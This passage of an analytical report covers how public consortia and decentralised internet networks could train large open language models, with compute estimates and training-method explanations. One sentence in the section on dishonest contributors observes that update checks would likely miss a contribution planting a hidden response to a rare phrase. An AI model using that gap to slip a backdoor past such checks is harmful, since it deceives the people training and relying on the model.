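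This may partly explain Apertus's mixed results in its first year. *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports more than 4 million downloads and some real-world uses, but also weaknesses on key tasks that limit its competitiveness. Tan and colleagues found that Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B had 6 million monthly downloads in May 2025, while Ai2's OLMo 2 7B had 29,000. Apertus's average of about 330,000 a month is high for a public model but far below Llama's figure.

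A public consortium does not need revenue, so it also has one less reason to close its model later. Politicians can still end its funding, but it is unlikely to keep its best model closed in order to charge for it, as Alibaba has done with Qwen4-Max.

### What public machines could train in 100 days

The Apertus run gives a measured speed to work from. Each GPU processed 723 tokens per second, and each token took 6 × 70 billion operations, so the speed was about 3.0 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. If all of Alps ran at that speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the total would be:

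10,752 × 3.04 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Failures and restarts slow real training runs. At 723 tokens per second each, 4,096 GPUs would process 15 trillion tokens in 59 days, but Hernández-Cano and colleagues consider 90 days realistic. The last column of the table therefore subtracts a third. It may still be too optimistic, because efficiency falls as more GPUs work together. The Swiss team measured 80% efficiency at 4,096 GPUs relative to its smallest test. For machines with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, the table assumes the same speed per chip as for Mistral Large 4.

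| Machine | AI chips | 100 days without interruption (FLOP) | After Apertus-like losses (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jean Zay, newest section (France) | 1,456 H100s | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Isambard-AI (UK) | about 5,000 GH200s | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 8.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Alps (Switzerland) | 10,752 GH200s | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| JUPITER (Germany, EU) | about 24,000 GH200s | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |
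| Equinox (US, Genesis Mission) | 10,000 Blackwell | 7.6 × 10²⁵ | 4.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Solstice (US, Genesis Mission), or one planned EU gigafactory | 100,000, assumed Blackwell | 7.6 × 10²⁶ | 4.9 × 10²⁶ |

Alps could therefore come close to the upper estimate of K3's training compute, and JUPITER could slightly exceed the record set by Llama 3.1 405B. A machine with 100,000 Blackwell chips would roughly match Grok 4's training compute.

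The record for total parameters is even easier to reach. A mixture of experts with 3 trillion total parameters, 50 billion of them active, would need 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. That is less compute than Apertus used, although a mixture of experts would probably use the chips less efficiently. A public consortium could train the largest open model by this measure with roughly the computer time it gets now.

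A national or academic collaboration that built the largest open model would have trouble finding users for it. Apertus 70B takes up about 150 gigabytes, so a hospital or ministry can run it on a few GPUs, whereas Moonshot recommends 64 accelerators for K3. Public builders who want schools and small firms to run their models have good reason to keep those models well below the record size.

### Will anyone hand over a whole machine?

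Training a language model for a hundred days on a whole supercomputer would use more than a quarter of the machine's capacity for the year. Climate and weather researchers who use Alps would have to stop work or go elsewhere, and so would JUPITER's users. A research council would have to tell hundreds of teams that one language model took priority over all their projects.

The Genesis Mission is unlikely to produce the largest open model either. President Trump launched it in November 2025 to speed up research in fields such as fusion and materials by connecting the US Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data. It includes plans for large scientific models, but an open general-purpose model isn't its main goal, and the laboratories may never release work with national security value.

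The EU's planned gigafactories seem better suited, since the European Commission wants them for training very large models. It plans up to five, with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and hopes to mobilise €20 billion. Private investors are to provide most of the money and will want paying customers, so a public consortium would have to pay for its computing time. At $4 per GPU-hour, using 100,000 chips for the 100 days would cost $960 million, and OpenEuroLLM's entire budget would cover less than five of those days.

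A collaboration is more likely to get a large share of an existing machine. Imanol Schlag, who co-leads the Swiss project, said in October 2026 that Apertus 2.0 would be the largest model the project could train on its own infrastructure, and that training was already under way on thousands of GPUs. At Apertus's overall pace, 4,096 GPUs would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in six months. That much compute would double the public record and reach about two-thirds of the upper estimate for K3. Blick also reports that the model should cost about the same to run as the current one, which suggests it may be a mixture of experts.

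### A CERN for AI

Several countries could jointly pay for a model that one country could not afford alone. Tan and colleagues mention two kinds of proposal, a "CERN for AI" and an "Airbus for AI". European states jointly fund CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, and their contributions depend on the size of their economies. An AI version would pool money, chips and staff in one institution. The Airbus version would combine many national bodies, each organised as a public utility.

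A national or academic collaboration could raise enough money. CERN's members contribute more than 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year. With the same income, an AI laboratory could rent the chips for about one training run of 10²⁷ FLOP every year, which is 26 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. That would leave little for experiments and staff, but the laboratory could spend a tenth as much on its main run and still set a record for open models.

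Speed is a harder problem. CERN approved its Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and switched it on in 2008. A collider stays useful for decades, while an AI chip is out of date in a few years and a model in about a year. CERN also had no company building a rival collider, whereas the members of a joint AI laboratory would have to agree on a site, languages and release rules while Moonshot or DeepSeek published another model.

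The Airbus version avoids some of these arguments because each country keeps its own institution and jobs. But it could scatter the chips and researchers that a very large training run needs in one place. It would work best if the members pooled their computing to train one base model, which each then adapted in its own country.

The AI Alliance (2026), a coalition of more than 200 organisations that IBM and Meta helped found, proposes something close to this in Project Tapestry. Institutions and countries would train a shared open model together without handing over their data, then make their own versions. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, advises the project. It was still moving from initial design to implementation when it launched in April. The project depends on the methods used in decentralised training because it would train the model across many sites.

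Tan and colleagues answer the objection that public AI would be slow, badly run and captured by special interests. They point to GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope as public successes. These projects show that governments can build difficult technology, but Hubble went into orbit years late with a misshapen mirror. Astronomers could wait for the repair because nobody else was offering a better telescope, whereas users of a flawed AI model would download a different one.

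### Build a model or adapt one?

The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) advises most governments not to train national models from scratch. It is written for "middle powers", countries with strong technology sectors but no realistic chance of overtaking the US or China. The institute argues that national models soon become obsolete and that most of the economic value comes from using AI. It therefore recommends that governments spend their money on people, datasets, tests and software that help them adapt open models made by others.

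Ukraine chose Google's open-weight Gemma as the basis for its national language model, and its acting digital minister writes in the institute's foreword that sovereignty means "owning the adaptation layer". Singapore similarly moved from its own pre-trained model to versions of Llama and Gemma. Mozilla's survey, as reported in Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026), suggests that better tools would also help. Only 51% of developers who use open models get them into production, compared with 63% for closed models, and Mozilla blames tools and trust more than the models' abilities.

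The institute is probably right for a single country with a limited budget. Adapting a model costs a small fraction of what pre-training one does, and the country can switch to a better base when one appears. An extra $100 million would not get most countries near the open frontier, but it could pay for a lot of translation, testing and training for civil servants.

The advice depends on companies continuing to publish good models, even though the institute itself warns that countries can become locked into the chips, clouds and standards that come with a foreign model. Mozilla's Raffi Krikorian shares that worry but draws the opposite lesson, arguing in Computer Weekly's *India AI Impact Summit* that a state concerned about sovereignty can't justify paying for a foreign company's complete AI system while neglecting domestic and open alternatives.

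Schlag gives a similar reason for Apertus, that Switzerland has no guarantee of access to foreign AI. Blick gives the example of Anthropic, which blocked access to Claude in June 2026 because of US export controls. This example applies less to open-weight models, because a country that was cut off would still have a working model, though it would slowly go out of date.

The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Tan and colleagues want public money for hosting, post-training and user data as well as pre-training, and say public AI is not meant to replace private labs. Most of that spending would also help a country that adapts Qwen or Gemma. The two sides mainly disagree about whether anyone should keep a public team that can pre-train a large model in case companies stop publishing theirs.

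A country that kept such a team would face the same free-rider problem as a consortium of companies, so a group of countries would be better suited to keeping one. Training a capable model every year or two, at the scale Apertus 2.0 may reach, would maintain the team's skills and give the member countries a fallback. The group would not need the largest open model to protect itself.

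## How can a model be trained over the internet?

Contributors can train a model over the internet if their computers exchange data rarely, compress what they send, or each hold only part of the model. The largest run of this kind, according to its developers, produced Covenant-72B, a dense model with 72 billion parameters. On several tests it matches Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally in 2023. The largest open models are now mixtures of experts, which are harder to train over slow connections.

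### The bandwidth problem

Ordinary data parallelism needs an exchange after every batch of text. Epoch AI calculated how long these exchanges would take for a model like DeepSeek-V3 on home connections of 60 megabits per second:

1. The model has 671 billion parameters, and the change to each one takes up 32 bits. One full update is therefore 2.1 × 10¹³ bits.
2. Each machine has to send an update and receive one, which doubles the traffic to 4.3 × 10¹³ bits.
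3. At 6 × 10⁷ bits per second, this takes about 716,000 seconds, or 8 days.
4. DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 updates. At 8 days each, they would take roughly 5,000 years.

DeepSeek's own cluster finished pre-training in under two months. With ordinary data parallelism at 60 megabits per second, machines could synchronise a model of at most about 600 million parameters within ten minutes.

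Home computers also differ in speed, disconnect without warning and belong to strangers. Epoch expects engineers to manage these problems and considers bandwidth more serious.

### Exchanging updates less often

DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, lets each site train alone for a while before it contacts the others. It works as follows:

1. Every site starts with a copy of the same weights, θ.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the text for H steps, without contacting anyone. These are the inner steps.
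3. Each site subtracts its new weights from θ to get the total change it has made.
4. The sites exchange these changes and average them.
5. Every site computes new weights, θ − α × (average change), where α sets the size of the move. This is the outer step.
6. All sites now hold the same weights again, and return to step 2.

If α is 1, the new weights are simply the average of all the sites' weights.

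The method divides the number of exchanges by H, the number of inner steps between them. According to Epoch, DiLoCo's developers used up to 500 inner steps with only a small loss of performance. In the DeepSeek example, 500 inner steps would cut communication time from 5,000 years to about ten.

The loss arises because each copy adapts to its own text between exchanges, and averaging the copies does not give the same model as training one on all the text together. The loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch cites experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase did the same, a network of 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single data centre to train an equally good model. This extrapolates far beyond eight sites, but it suggests that a few large contributors are better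 than many small ones.

### Sending smaller updates

Quantisation means writing each number with fewer bits. INTELLECT-1 used 8 bits instead of 32, which cut the traffic to a quarter. Later experiments used 4 bits, which cuts it to an eighth and would shorten the ten years in the DeepSeek example to about 15 months. The drawback is that quantisation introduces rounding error in every number.

Sparsification means sending only some of the changes, usually the largest. Covenant-72B combined it with quantisation and local steps in a method called SparseLoCo. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how each machine divided its changes into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest from each block. Each of these took 2 bits for the value and 12 bits for its position in the block, since 2¹² is 4,096. The saving follows directly:

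- full block: 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits
- compressed block: 64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits
- ratio: 131,072 / 896 ≈ 146

Most of the remaining data is addresses. A more efficient code could have cut each address from 12 bits to close to 7.4, but the developers found that it required too much extra computation.

Sending 64 changes and discarding the other 4,032 would seriously harm training, so each machine stores what it left out and adds it to the next round's changes, a method called error feedback. If e is the stored remainder and Δ is the new change, the machine compresses βe + Δ, sends the result, and stores the difference between the two as the new e. Covenant-72B used β = 0.95, so the remainder shrinks by 5% each round.

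For example, suppose a weight changes by 1 unit every round, but only changes above 2.5 are large enough to send. After the first round, the machine has stored 1. In the second, the stored 1 shrinks to 0.95 and the new change brings the total to 1.95, which is still too small. In the third, the total reaches about 2.85 and the machine sends it. The change still arrives, two rounds late and slightly reduced.

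Machines can also exchange compressed updates at every step instead of training alone between exchanges. The start-up Nous Research did this for its 40-billion-parameter model Consilience, using an optimiser called DeMo that holds back small changes until they add up to a significant one.

### Training while the data travel

With the methods described so far, GPUs still sit idle during each exchange. INTELLECT-1's machines trained for about 38 minutes and then waited 7 minutes, according to Epoch, or 8.3 minutes, according to Lidin and colleagues.

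Streaming DiLoCo avoids most of the waiting by splitting the parameters into groups and synchronising one group at a time while training continues. Epoch estimates that this method, combined with local steps and 4-bit numbers, needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism.

Each average is out of date by the time it arrives, because the machine has kept training. Pluralis Research's system therefore adds a correction to each weight instead of overwriting it. Suppose a weight is 10 when an exchange begins and the group's average turns out to be 12, but the machine has meanwhile moved its own copy to 11. Overwriting would set the weight to 12 and erase the machine's latest training. Pluralis's system adds the difference between 12 and 10 to the current value, which gives 13.

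Epoch estimates that 4-bit numbers and moderate sparsification would have let INTELLECT-1's network train a model eight times larger on the same connections, and that overlapping communication with computation would have allowed a further doubling. Training the resulting 160-billion-parameter model on proportionally more text would take about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 40% of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B. The estimate covers only bandwidth, and the network would also need far more chips. Epoch warns that some of these methods are untested at scale or in combination.

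### Splitting the model between machines

DiLoCo and its successors need a full copy of the model at every site, which excludes anyone with a single graphics card. The alternative is pipeline parallelism, which gives each machine only a few layers.

Long (2024) argues in *Decentralized Training Looms* that most layers fit on consumer hardware, since one layer of Llama 3 70B takes up about 2 gigabytes. Long founded Pluralis, so he has a stake in the argument. His main evidence is SWARM, a research system in which several machines hold copies of each group of layers, so work can bypass any that are slow or missing. SWARM trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters over connections of 200 megabits per second, at about half the normal speed.

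Pipelines become more efficient as models get wider. Doubling the width of a layer doubles the data it passes on but quadruples the arithmetic inside it, so each machine has more time to send the same amount of data.

The traffic is still heavy, because the machines exchange results for every small batch rather than just once per update. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for the 8.6-billion-parameter model that Pluralis trained with its Agora system. Each token passes between layers as a list of 5,120 numbers of 32 bits each, and a passage has 4,096 tokens, so each handover is 4,096 × 5,120 × 32 bits, or 671 megabits. Sending that at 200 megabits per second takes over three seconds, while Agora's machines typically needed about a quarter of a second to do the calculation itself.

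Pluralis's solution relies on the fact that each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, which starts as the token's original list of numbers. Pluralis restricts the layers so that their outputs are all combinations of the same 51 or so basic patterns. The sender subtracts the fixed part of the original list, which the receiver already knows, and sends only the amount of each pattern. This makes the traffic 100 times smaller, and the receiver can still rebuild the full list exactly.

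No information is lost in transmission, but the restriction makes the model less flexible. The model has 8.6 billion trainable parameters, while an unrestricted model of the same shape would have about 12 billion. Avraham and colleagues found no harm to training in tests with 1 billion parameters. Their main comparison for the larger model has the same restriction on both sides, so it doesn't measure the restriction's effect.

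Agora also has to keep the copies of each group of layers synchronised. Every 20 updates, the machines average a different 5% of their weights, so each weight gets averaged once every 400 updates. The copies drift apart in between, so the forward and backward passes for a batch have to go through the same copies. When Pluralis let the backward pass go to any available machine, the 1-billion-parameter model learned noticeably more slowly.

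### Why reinforcement learning is easier

Most of the computation in reinforcement learning is generating attempts at problems, which contributors' computers can do without communicating with each other. Each computer needs the current model and a set of problems, and sends back only text. A few central machines then use this text to calculate the changes to the weights.

In asynchronous reinforcement learning, contributors can generate attempts with an older version of the model, often two to five updates old, while the next one downloads. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes, which takes 43 minutes to download at 200 megabits per second. That would be far too slow for exchanges after every batch of pre-training, but it is tolerable here because the machine can keep generating attempts during the download.

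INTELLECT-2 was trained this way. Prime Intellect's system discarded groups of attempts that all scored the same, because the model could learn nothing from them, and had the contributors generate more. This shifted even more of the work to the contributors, who ended up supplying four times as much computing as the machines that updated the weights.

The method requires a good model that someone has already pre-trained, and every contributor needs enough memory to run it. Contributors can reduce the memory each of them needs by splitting the model between them, as they did in another Prime Intellect project, which generated training data.

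### Drop-outs and dishonest contributors

Machines fail in data centres too. Avraham and colleagues note that Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Meta could restart from a saved copy each time because it owned the hardware. In an open network, machines leave so often that restarting each time would take up much of the run.

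Covenant-72B coped with peers leaving by having spare contributors. Each peer had at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, and the system accepted updates from at most 20 peers per round. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates each round and the system used updates from 16.9 of them, so another peer could usually take over when one left. At least 70 peers took part over the whole run.

Anyone with the hardware could join and earn rewards through a blockchain called Bittensor, which gave people a reason to cheat. A program called Gauntlet therefore checked the submissions:

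- It measured the model's error on a small sample of text before and after applying a peer's update, and ranked the peers by how much they improved it.
- It compared the improvement on the text assigned to that peer with the improvement on other text. A peer that had copied someone else's update would tend to do worse on its own text, and got a negative score.
- The system scaled all updates to a similar size, so that no single peer could overwhelm the rest.

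These checks are good at catching laziness and crude sabotage. They would probably miss an update that improved the model overall but also taught it a hidden response to some rare phrase, because a small sample of ordinary text is unlikely to contain the phrase.

Agora relies more on screening machines before they join. A central service called the Authorizer tests each machine's memory and connection, verifies that it is running unmodified software, and gives it a signed pass that expires. New machines first spend 400 updates receiving averaged weights without contributing, then another 100 processing text that doesn't count. Agora removes any machine that fails two out of three averaging rounds. Pluralis set this rule after an experiment in which training slowed badly once fewer than about 85% of machines completed each round.

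Both projects had central parts that could fail or that someone could switch off, although both describe themselves as "permissionless". Covenant's peers exchanged updates through storage from the cloud company Cloudflare, and only Pluralis could admit machines to Agora. Pluralis limited the run to about 60 outside machines at a time and admitted 208 of the 612 internet addresses that applied.

### How good are the models?

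Lidin and colleagues used the same software to test three models trained over the internet and three trained in data centres. The scores are percentages of correct answers. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible ending to a passage. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, and MMLU tests academic and professional knowledge. Guessing gives about 25% on each. The compute figures are calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens.

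| Model | Trained | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² | 70.3 | 44.8 | 32.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | Data centre | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | 76.2 | 45.1 | 41.7 |
| Consilience | Over the internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 63.7 | 31.1 | 24.2 |
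| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 80.6 | 56.8 | 67.1 |
| LLM360 K2 | Data centre | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 82.9 | 53.8 | 65.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | Data centre | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 84.3 | 57.4 | 65.6 |

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on up to 14 machines from approved contributors, each with eight H100s. The model does worse than Llama 2 7B on all three tests, although Llama 2 7B was trained with 40% more compute. Consilience does worse than INTELLECT-1 despite being four times larger. Its MMLU score is no better than guessing, though that score comes from the first stage of an unfinished project.

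Covenant-72B is the first of the three to perform about as well as conventional models of its size. It beats the two it was compared with on MMLU and loses to both on HellaSwag. Results for the chat versions are also mixed. Covenant's chat version scores 64.7% on a test of following instructions, compared with 45.5% for that of LLM360 K2 (unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2), but 63.9% on school mathematics problems, compared with K2's 79.0%.

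This is a real achievement, but it doesn't rule out a loss of quality from training over the internet. Covenant AI, the start-up behind the model, had newer and better-filtered text than Meta had in 2023, which may have made up for losses from compression. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled. They also compare Covenant-72B with old models. Covenant-72B took slightly more compute to train than BLOOM did in 2022, but only about a thirteenth as much as the Swiss model Apertus.

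Peers in this run trained for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates for an average of 70 seconds, so their GPUs were busy 94.5% of the time, compared with about 82% for INTELLECT-1.

However, those 70 seconds are hard to reconcile with the "commodity" internet connections in the paper. At a compression ratio of 146, each peer's update is about 16 gigabits. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. At those speeds, uploading an update would take over two minutes, and downloading updates from 19 other peers would take ten. The figures roughly agree if the limits applied to each of a peer's eight GPUs, giving each peer a download speed of 4 gigabits per second. Few homes have a connection that fast or eight B200s, which would cost nearly half a million dollars at about $60,000 each. So most contributors were probably renting space in data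 centres or running small ones.

Agora came much closer to the idea of volunteers training a model on home computers. From 14 May to 23 June 2026, 176 people and organisations contributed 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards. Each machine needed a card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory and a download speed of at least 200 megabits per second. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The resulting model, Pluralis-8B, was trained on 500 billion tokens using 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, about half the compute used for INTELLECT-1.

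Pluralis compared Agora with a run of the same restricted design on a conventional cluster. The conventional run had a slightly lower error, but Pluralis stopped it after 27,000 of 60,000 updates. The small gap suggests that slow connections and participants constantly leaving did little harm to learning, at least up to that point. Agora used its hardware less efficiently, processing 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100s with the same rated computing speed would have.

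More bandwidth would not have helped much, because contributors with faster connections did no more work than those near the minimum. Delay mattered more. Machines with the shortest delays processed 98 batches a minute, while those with the longest processed 58, though the latter also tended to have weaker graphics cards.

Volunteers supplied only part of the computing. Pluralis ran the first and last groups of layers itself. Those groups contain 12 of the model's 32 layers, and the machines running them provided 30% of the pooled computing speed. Pluralis also kept four of its own machines in every group in between.

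0G Labs (2026) announced in a press release that it had already trained a larger model in July 2025, together with China Mobile, over connections of 1 gigabit per second. The model would have 107 billion parameters, 48% more than Covenant-72B. But a parameter count doesn't show how long the company trained the model or how well it works, and 0G Labs promised to publish weights only for a new version, which it had just begun to train. Until outsiders can test that version, Covenant-72B has the better-documented claim to the record.

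### A network does not have to publish its model

Covenant AI released its weights under the Apache licence, and with DiLoCo-type methods every participant has a full copy anyway. In a pipeline, each participant has only a few layers, and Pluralis wants to prevent participants from obtaining the full model. Its researchers argue that nobody will recover the cost of training a very large model if contributors can take a copy. They want the network to charge for access and share the revenue.

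A contributor could still leave and rejoin until it had collected every group of layers. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence in which neighbouring machines regularly apply a random transformation to one side of their boundary and its inverse to the other. The two cancel out, so the model works as before, but layers copied at different times no longer fit together. In tests on models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, repairing a model assembled from such layers took at least 60% as many tokens as training from scratch.

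The resulting model would not be open-weight, because none of the many people who trained it could download it. The organiser may be an exception. In the Agora run, Pluralis had machines in every group of layers and regularly saved copies to its own storage, so it could presumably have assembled the full model.

### What nobody has shown at a trillion parameters

These runs all trained dense models with at most 72 billion parameters. A model with a trillion would raise several problems at once.

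The first is memory. A full copy of Covenant-72B and everything needed to train it takes up most of the memory of a machine with eight B200 GPUs. If memory needs grow in proportion to model size, each site training a trillion-parameter model would need about 110 of these GPUs, costing nearly $7 million. The network would then consist of small data centres. Anyone joining late would also have to download at least 2 terabytes of weights, which would take nine hours at 500 megabits per second.

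Splitting the model reduces the memory each machine needs, but only to a limit. Long suggested in 2024 that a network could reach a trillion parameters by making the model very deep. With layers the size of Llama 3 70B's, the model would need about 1,000 of them, compared with Llama's 80. Avraham and colleagues point out that each extra group of layers adds another trip across the internet for every batch. Wider layers would use the connections more efficiently, but they soon become too large for a consumer graphics card. A trillion-parameter model with 60 layers would have about 17 billion parameters per layer, which take up 33 gigabytes before the additional memory needed for training.

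Mixtures of experts make the communication problem worse because sites have to exchange changes to all the parameters, however few each token uses. Kimi K2 has 1 trillion parameters, 14 times as many as Covenant-72B, but uses only 32 billion for each token, less than half as many as Covenant-72B. If Covenant's peers had trained such a model with the same settings, connections and computing speed, each round would have taken about 9 minutes of computing and 16 minutes of communication, leaving the GPUs idle almost two-thirds of the time. The peers would also have needed more GPUs to hold the model in memory. These would have shortened the computing and left the GPUs idle for an even larger share of the time, unless the peers also processed more text per round.

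Expert parallelism across sites is no solution, because every token would have to cross the internet and back in every layer.

In *FoMoE*, Sani, Cao and colleagues (2026) offer a partial remedy in which each site stores and trains only some of the experts, plus the parts of the model that every token uses. When the router picks an expert that the site doesn't have, the token skips it. In their tests, this cut communication by a factor of up to 1.42 compared with other efficient methods and made training up to 1.4 times faster, without making the model measurably worse at predicting text.

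Those tests used identical machines with steady connections, and the results for models of around 100 billion parameters come from calculations, not training runs. The saving is also small compared with the extra communication that larger models can require. A model shaped like Kimi K2 needs about 31 times as much communication per unit of computing as Covenant-72B.

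## How much computing power could a decentralised network gather?

A decentralised network could probably gather enough computing power to match the largest Chinese training runs of 2026, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Volunteers have pooled roughly that much for medical research. But Covenant-72B, the largest well-documented model trained over the internet, took only 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a fortieth as much. At current prices, paying contributors for a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about four times as much as renting an ordinary cluster.

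### Epoch AI's projection

Epoch AI reported in December 2025 that the compute used in decentralised training runs had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or roughly 20-fold a year. The largest closed runs had recently been growing more slowly, at fivefold a year, but they were still about 1,000 times larger.

If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of 20 / 5 = 4 each year, and the time needed to close it would be:

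years = ln(gap) / ln(4)

Decentralised training would take 5.0 years to close a 1,000-fold gap in training compute. Epoch AI estimates five and a half years, which fits the gap of about 1,700-fold between Grok 4 and Nous Research's Consilience. On that estimate, decentralised training would catch up in about 2031, so Epoch concludes that it won't do so this decade.

The 20-fold growth rate is a poor guide to the future because the growth started from almost nothing. Dividing Consilience's 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP by 600,000 gives about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which one H100 could do in under half an hour. A project that small can grow quickly by recruiting a few dozen more machines, but growing 20-fold from Covenant-72B would take hundreds of the most expensive servers on the market.

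### Idle chips, Folding@home and Bitcoin

Epoch AI uses three comparisons to estimate how large a decentralised network could become. One is with the world's stock of AI chips, which is equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s. The largest data centres hold about 300,000 each, less than 2% of the total. At 35% of peak speed, about 6,700 H100s could perform 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, so a network could do this with about 1/2,300 of the world's stock.

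However, an idle chip isn't necessarily available. Cloud companies can rent out their spare hours, and Transformer reports that only around a dozen companies own data centres able to supply a frontier training run. Devices that do join a network are often switched off or busy. More than 335,000 phones have joined Acurast, which pools smartphones for other kinds of computing, but only about 40,000 are fully active on an average day, according to company figures in *Can decentralized phone networks power the AI revolution?* (Comben, 2026).

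Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, simulates how proteins move. It reached a peak of 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, which over 100 days (8.64 million seconds) comes to:

2.43 × 10¹⁸ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Kryś and colleagues warn against applying this figure directly to AI, because training involves very different calculations. Folding@home's computers could also work on separate simulations without constantly exchanging data. Many people joined in 2020 to help coronavirus research, and fewer might donate electricity to train a chatbot when companies already offer good ones for free.

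The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect, because newer graphics cards are many times faster at the arithmetic used in training than those in Folding@home. At its peak, Folding@home had about 280,000 GPUs, which averaged only about 8 × 10¹² FLOP per second each. Pluralis's Agora run averaged about 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, using Pluralis's own machines and about 60 outside machines at a time. Reaching 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days would take about 260 times that speed, or at least 15,000 outside machines. That is far fewer than Folding@home had, although each would need a large graphics card and a fast connection.

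The Bitcoin comparison converts the cost of the mining network into AI computing power. Bitcoin miners earn coins by running specialised machines that compete to solve a numerical puzzle. Epoch AI multiplies one mining company's cost of $30 million for each exahash (10¹⁸ guesses) per second by the network's 943 exahashes per second, which gives about $28 billion, rounded up to $30 billion. Spent on AI, the same money would buy a site using about a gigawatt of power, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

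Bitcoin's machines can't train a language model, so a training network would have to buy different equipment. Bitcoin shows that a financial reward can attract $30 billion from many separate investors, but it doesn't show that AI training could offer such a reward. Miners earn coins they can sell straight away, whereas contributors to a training run help make a model that may be worthless, especially if a company publishes a better one first.

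Epoch AI infers from Folding@home and Bitcoin that the largest decentralised training networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, and that longer training runs would raise the possible increase in training compute to between 50- and 5,000-fold. It concludes that the current growth rate could last three to six years. That seems too long, because at 20-fold growth a year, a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8 years.

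Epoch may also have overstated the size of the network that trained Covenant-72B, which it put at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. The settings that Lidin and colleagues report imply a much lower speed:

1. Each peer processed 30 batches of 192 passages per round, with 2,048 tokens in each passage, or 11.8 million tokens.
2. The system used updates from an average of 16.9 peers, so a round covered about 199 million tokens.
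3. A round took 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication, so the network processed about 157,000 tokens per second.
4. At 6 × 72 billion operations per token, that is 6.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

At this speed, the run would take about 81 days without interruptions, compared with six days at Epoch's figure. The lower speed also fits Epoch's estimate of the room for growth, because Folding@home's peak was 36 times higher. At the lower speed, the network is over 4,000 times slower than the largest AI data centres, compared with the 300 times that Epoch gives.

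### The distance to the open frontier

To build the largest open model, a network would have to match the largest Chinese runs rather than Grok 4. Those runs used about 42 times as much computing power as Covenant-72B. If the open frontier stood still and decentralised training grew 20-fold each year, closing that gap would take ln(42) / ln(20) years, or about 15 months.

The 2026 runs did not keep up that pace. INTELLECT-1 used 6 × 10²² FLOP in late 2024, and Covenant-72B used eight times as much about 15 months later, so compute grew roughly 5 times a year. If growth had continued at 20 times a year, the largest run would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by March 2026 and the open frontier by December. If no larger run has been completed since March, growth has averaged only about 3 times a year over the two years.

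Other well-publicised runs of 2026 were smaller than they sounded. Macrocosmos, a start-up, trained a model with 100 billion parameters, more than Covenant-72B has. But Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that the company stopped after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. The run used roughly 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a seven-hundredth of Covenant-72B's compute. The company describes it as a test of the system, and the run showed that 48 separate GPUs could train such a model at about 65% of data-centre speed.

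In late September, a team called Chutes announced a $6,500 training run for an 8-billion-parameter model on gaming cards, according to BrandingBuzz.Agency's press release *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026). At $4 per hour for a data-centre GPU, $6,500 would buy about 1% of the compute used to train Covenant-72B.

The most ambitious plan came from the people who took over the Covenant network. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports that in April they announced a 1-trillion-parameter model for May. If the model were dense and used as many tokens as Covenant-72B, training it would take 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to put decentralised training back on the 20-fold trend. That would take about three years at the Covenant run's average speed, so the network would need many more machines.

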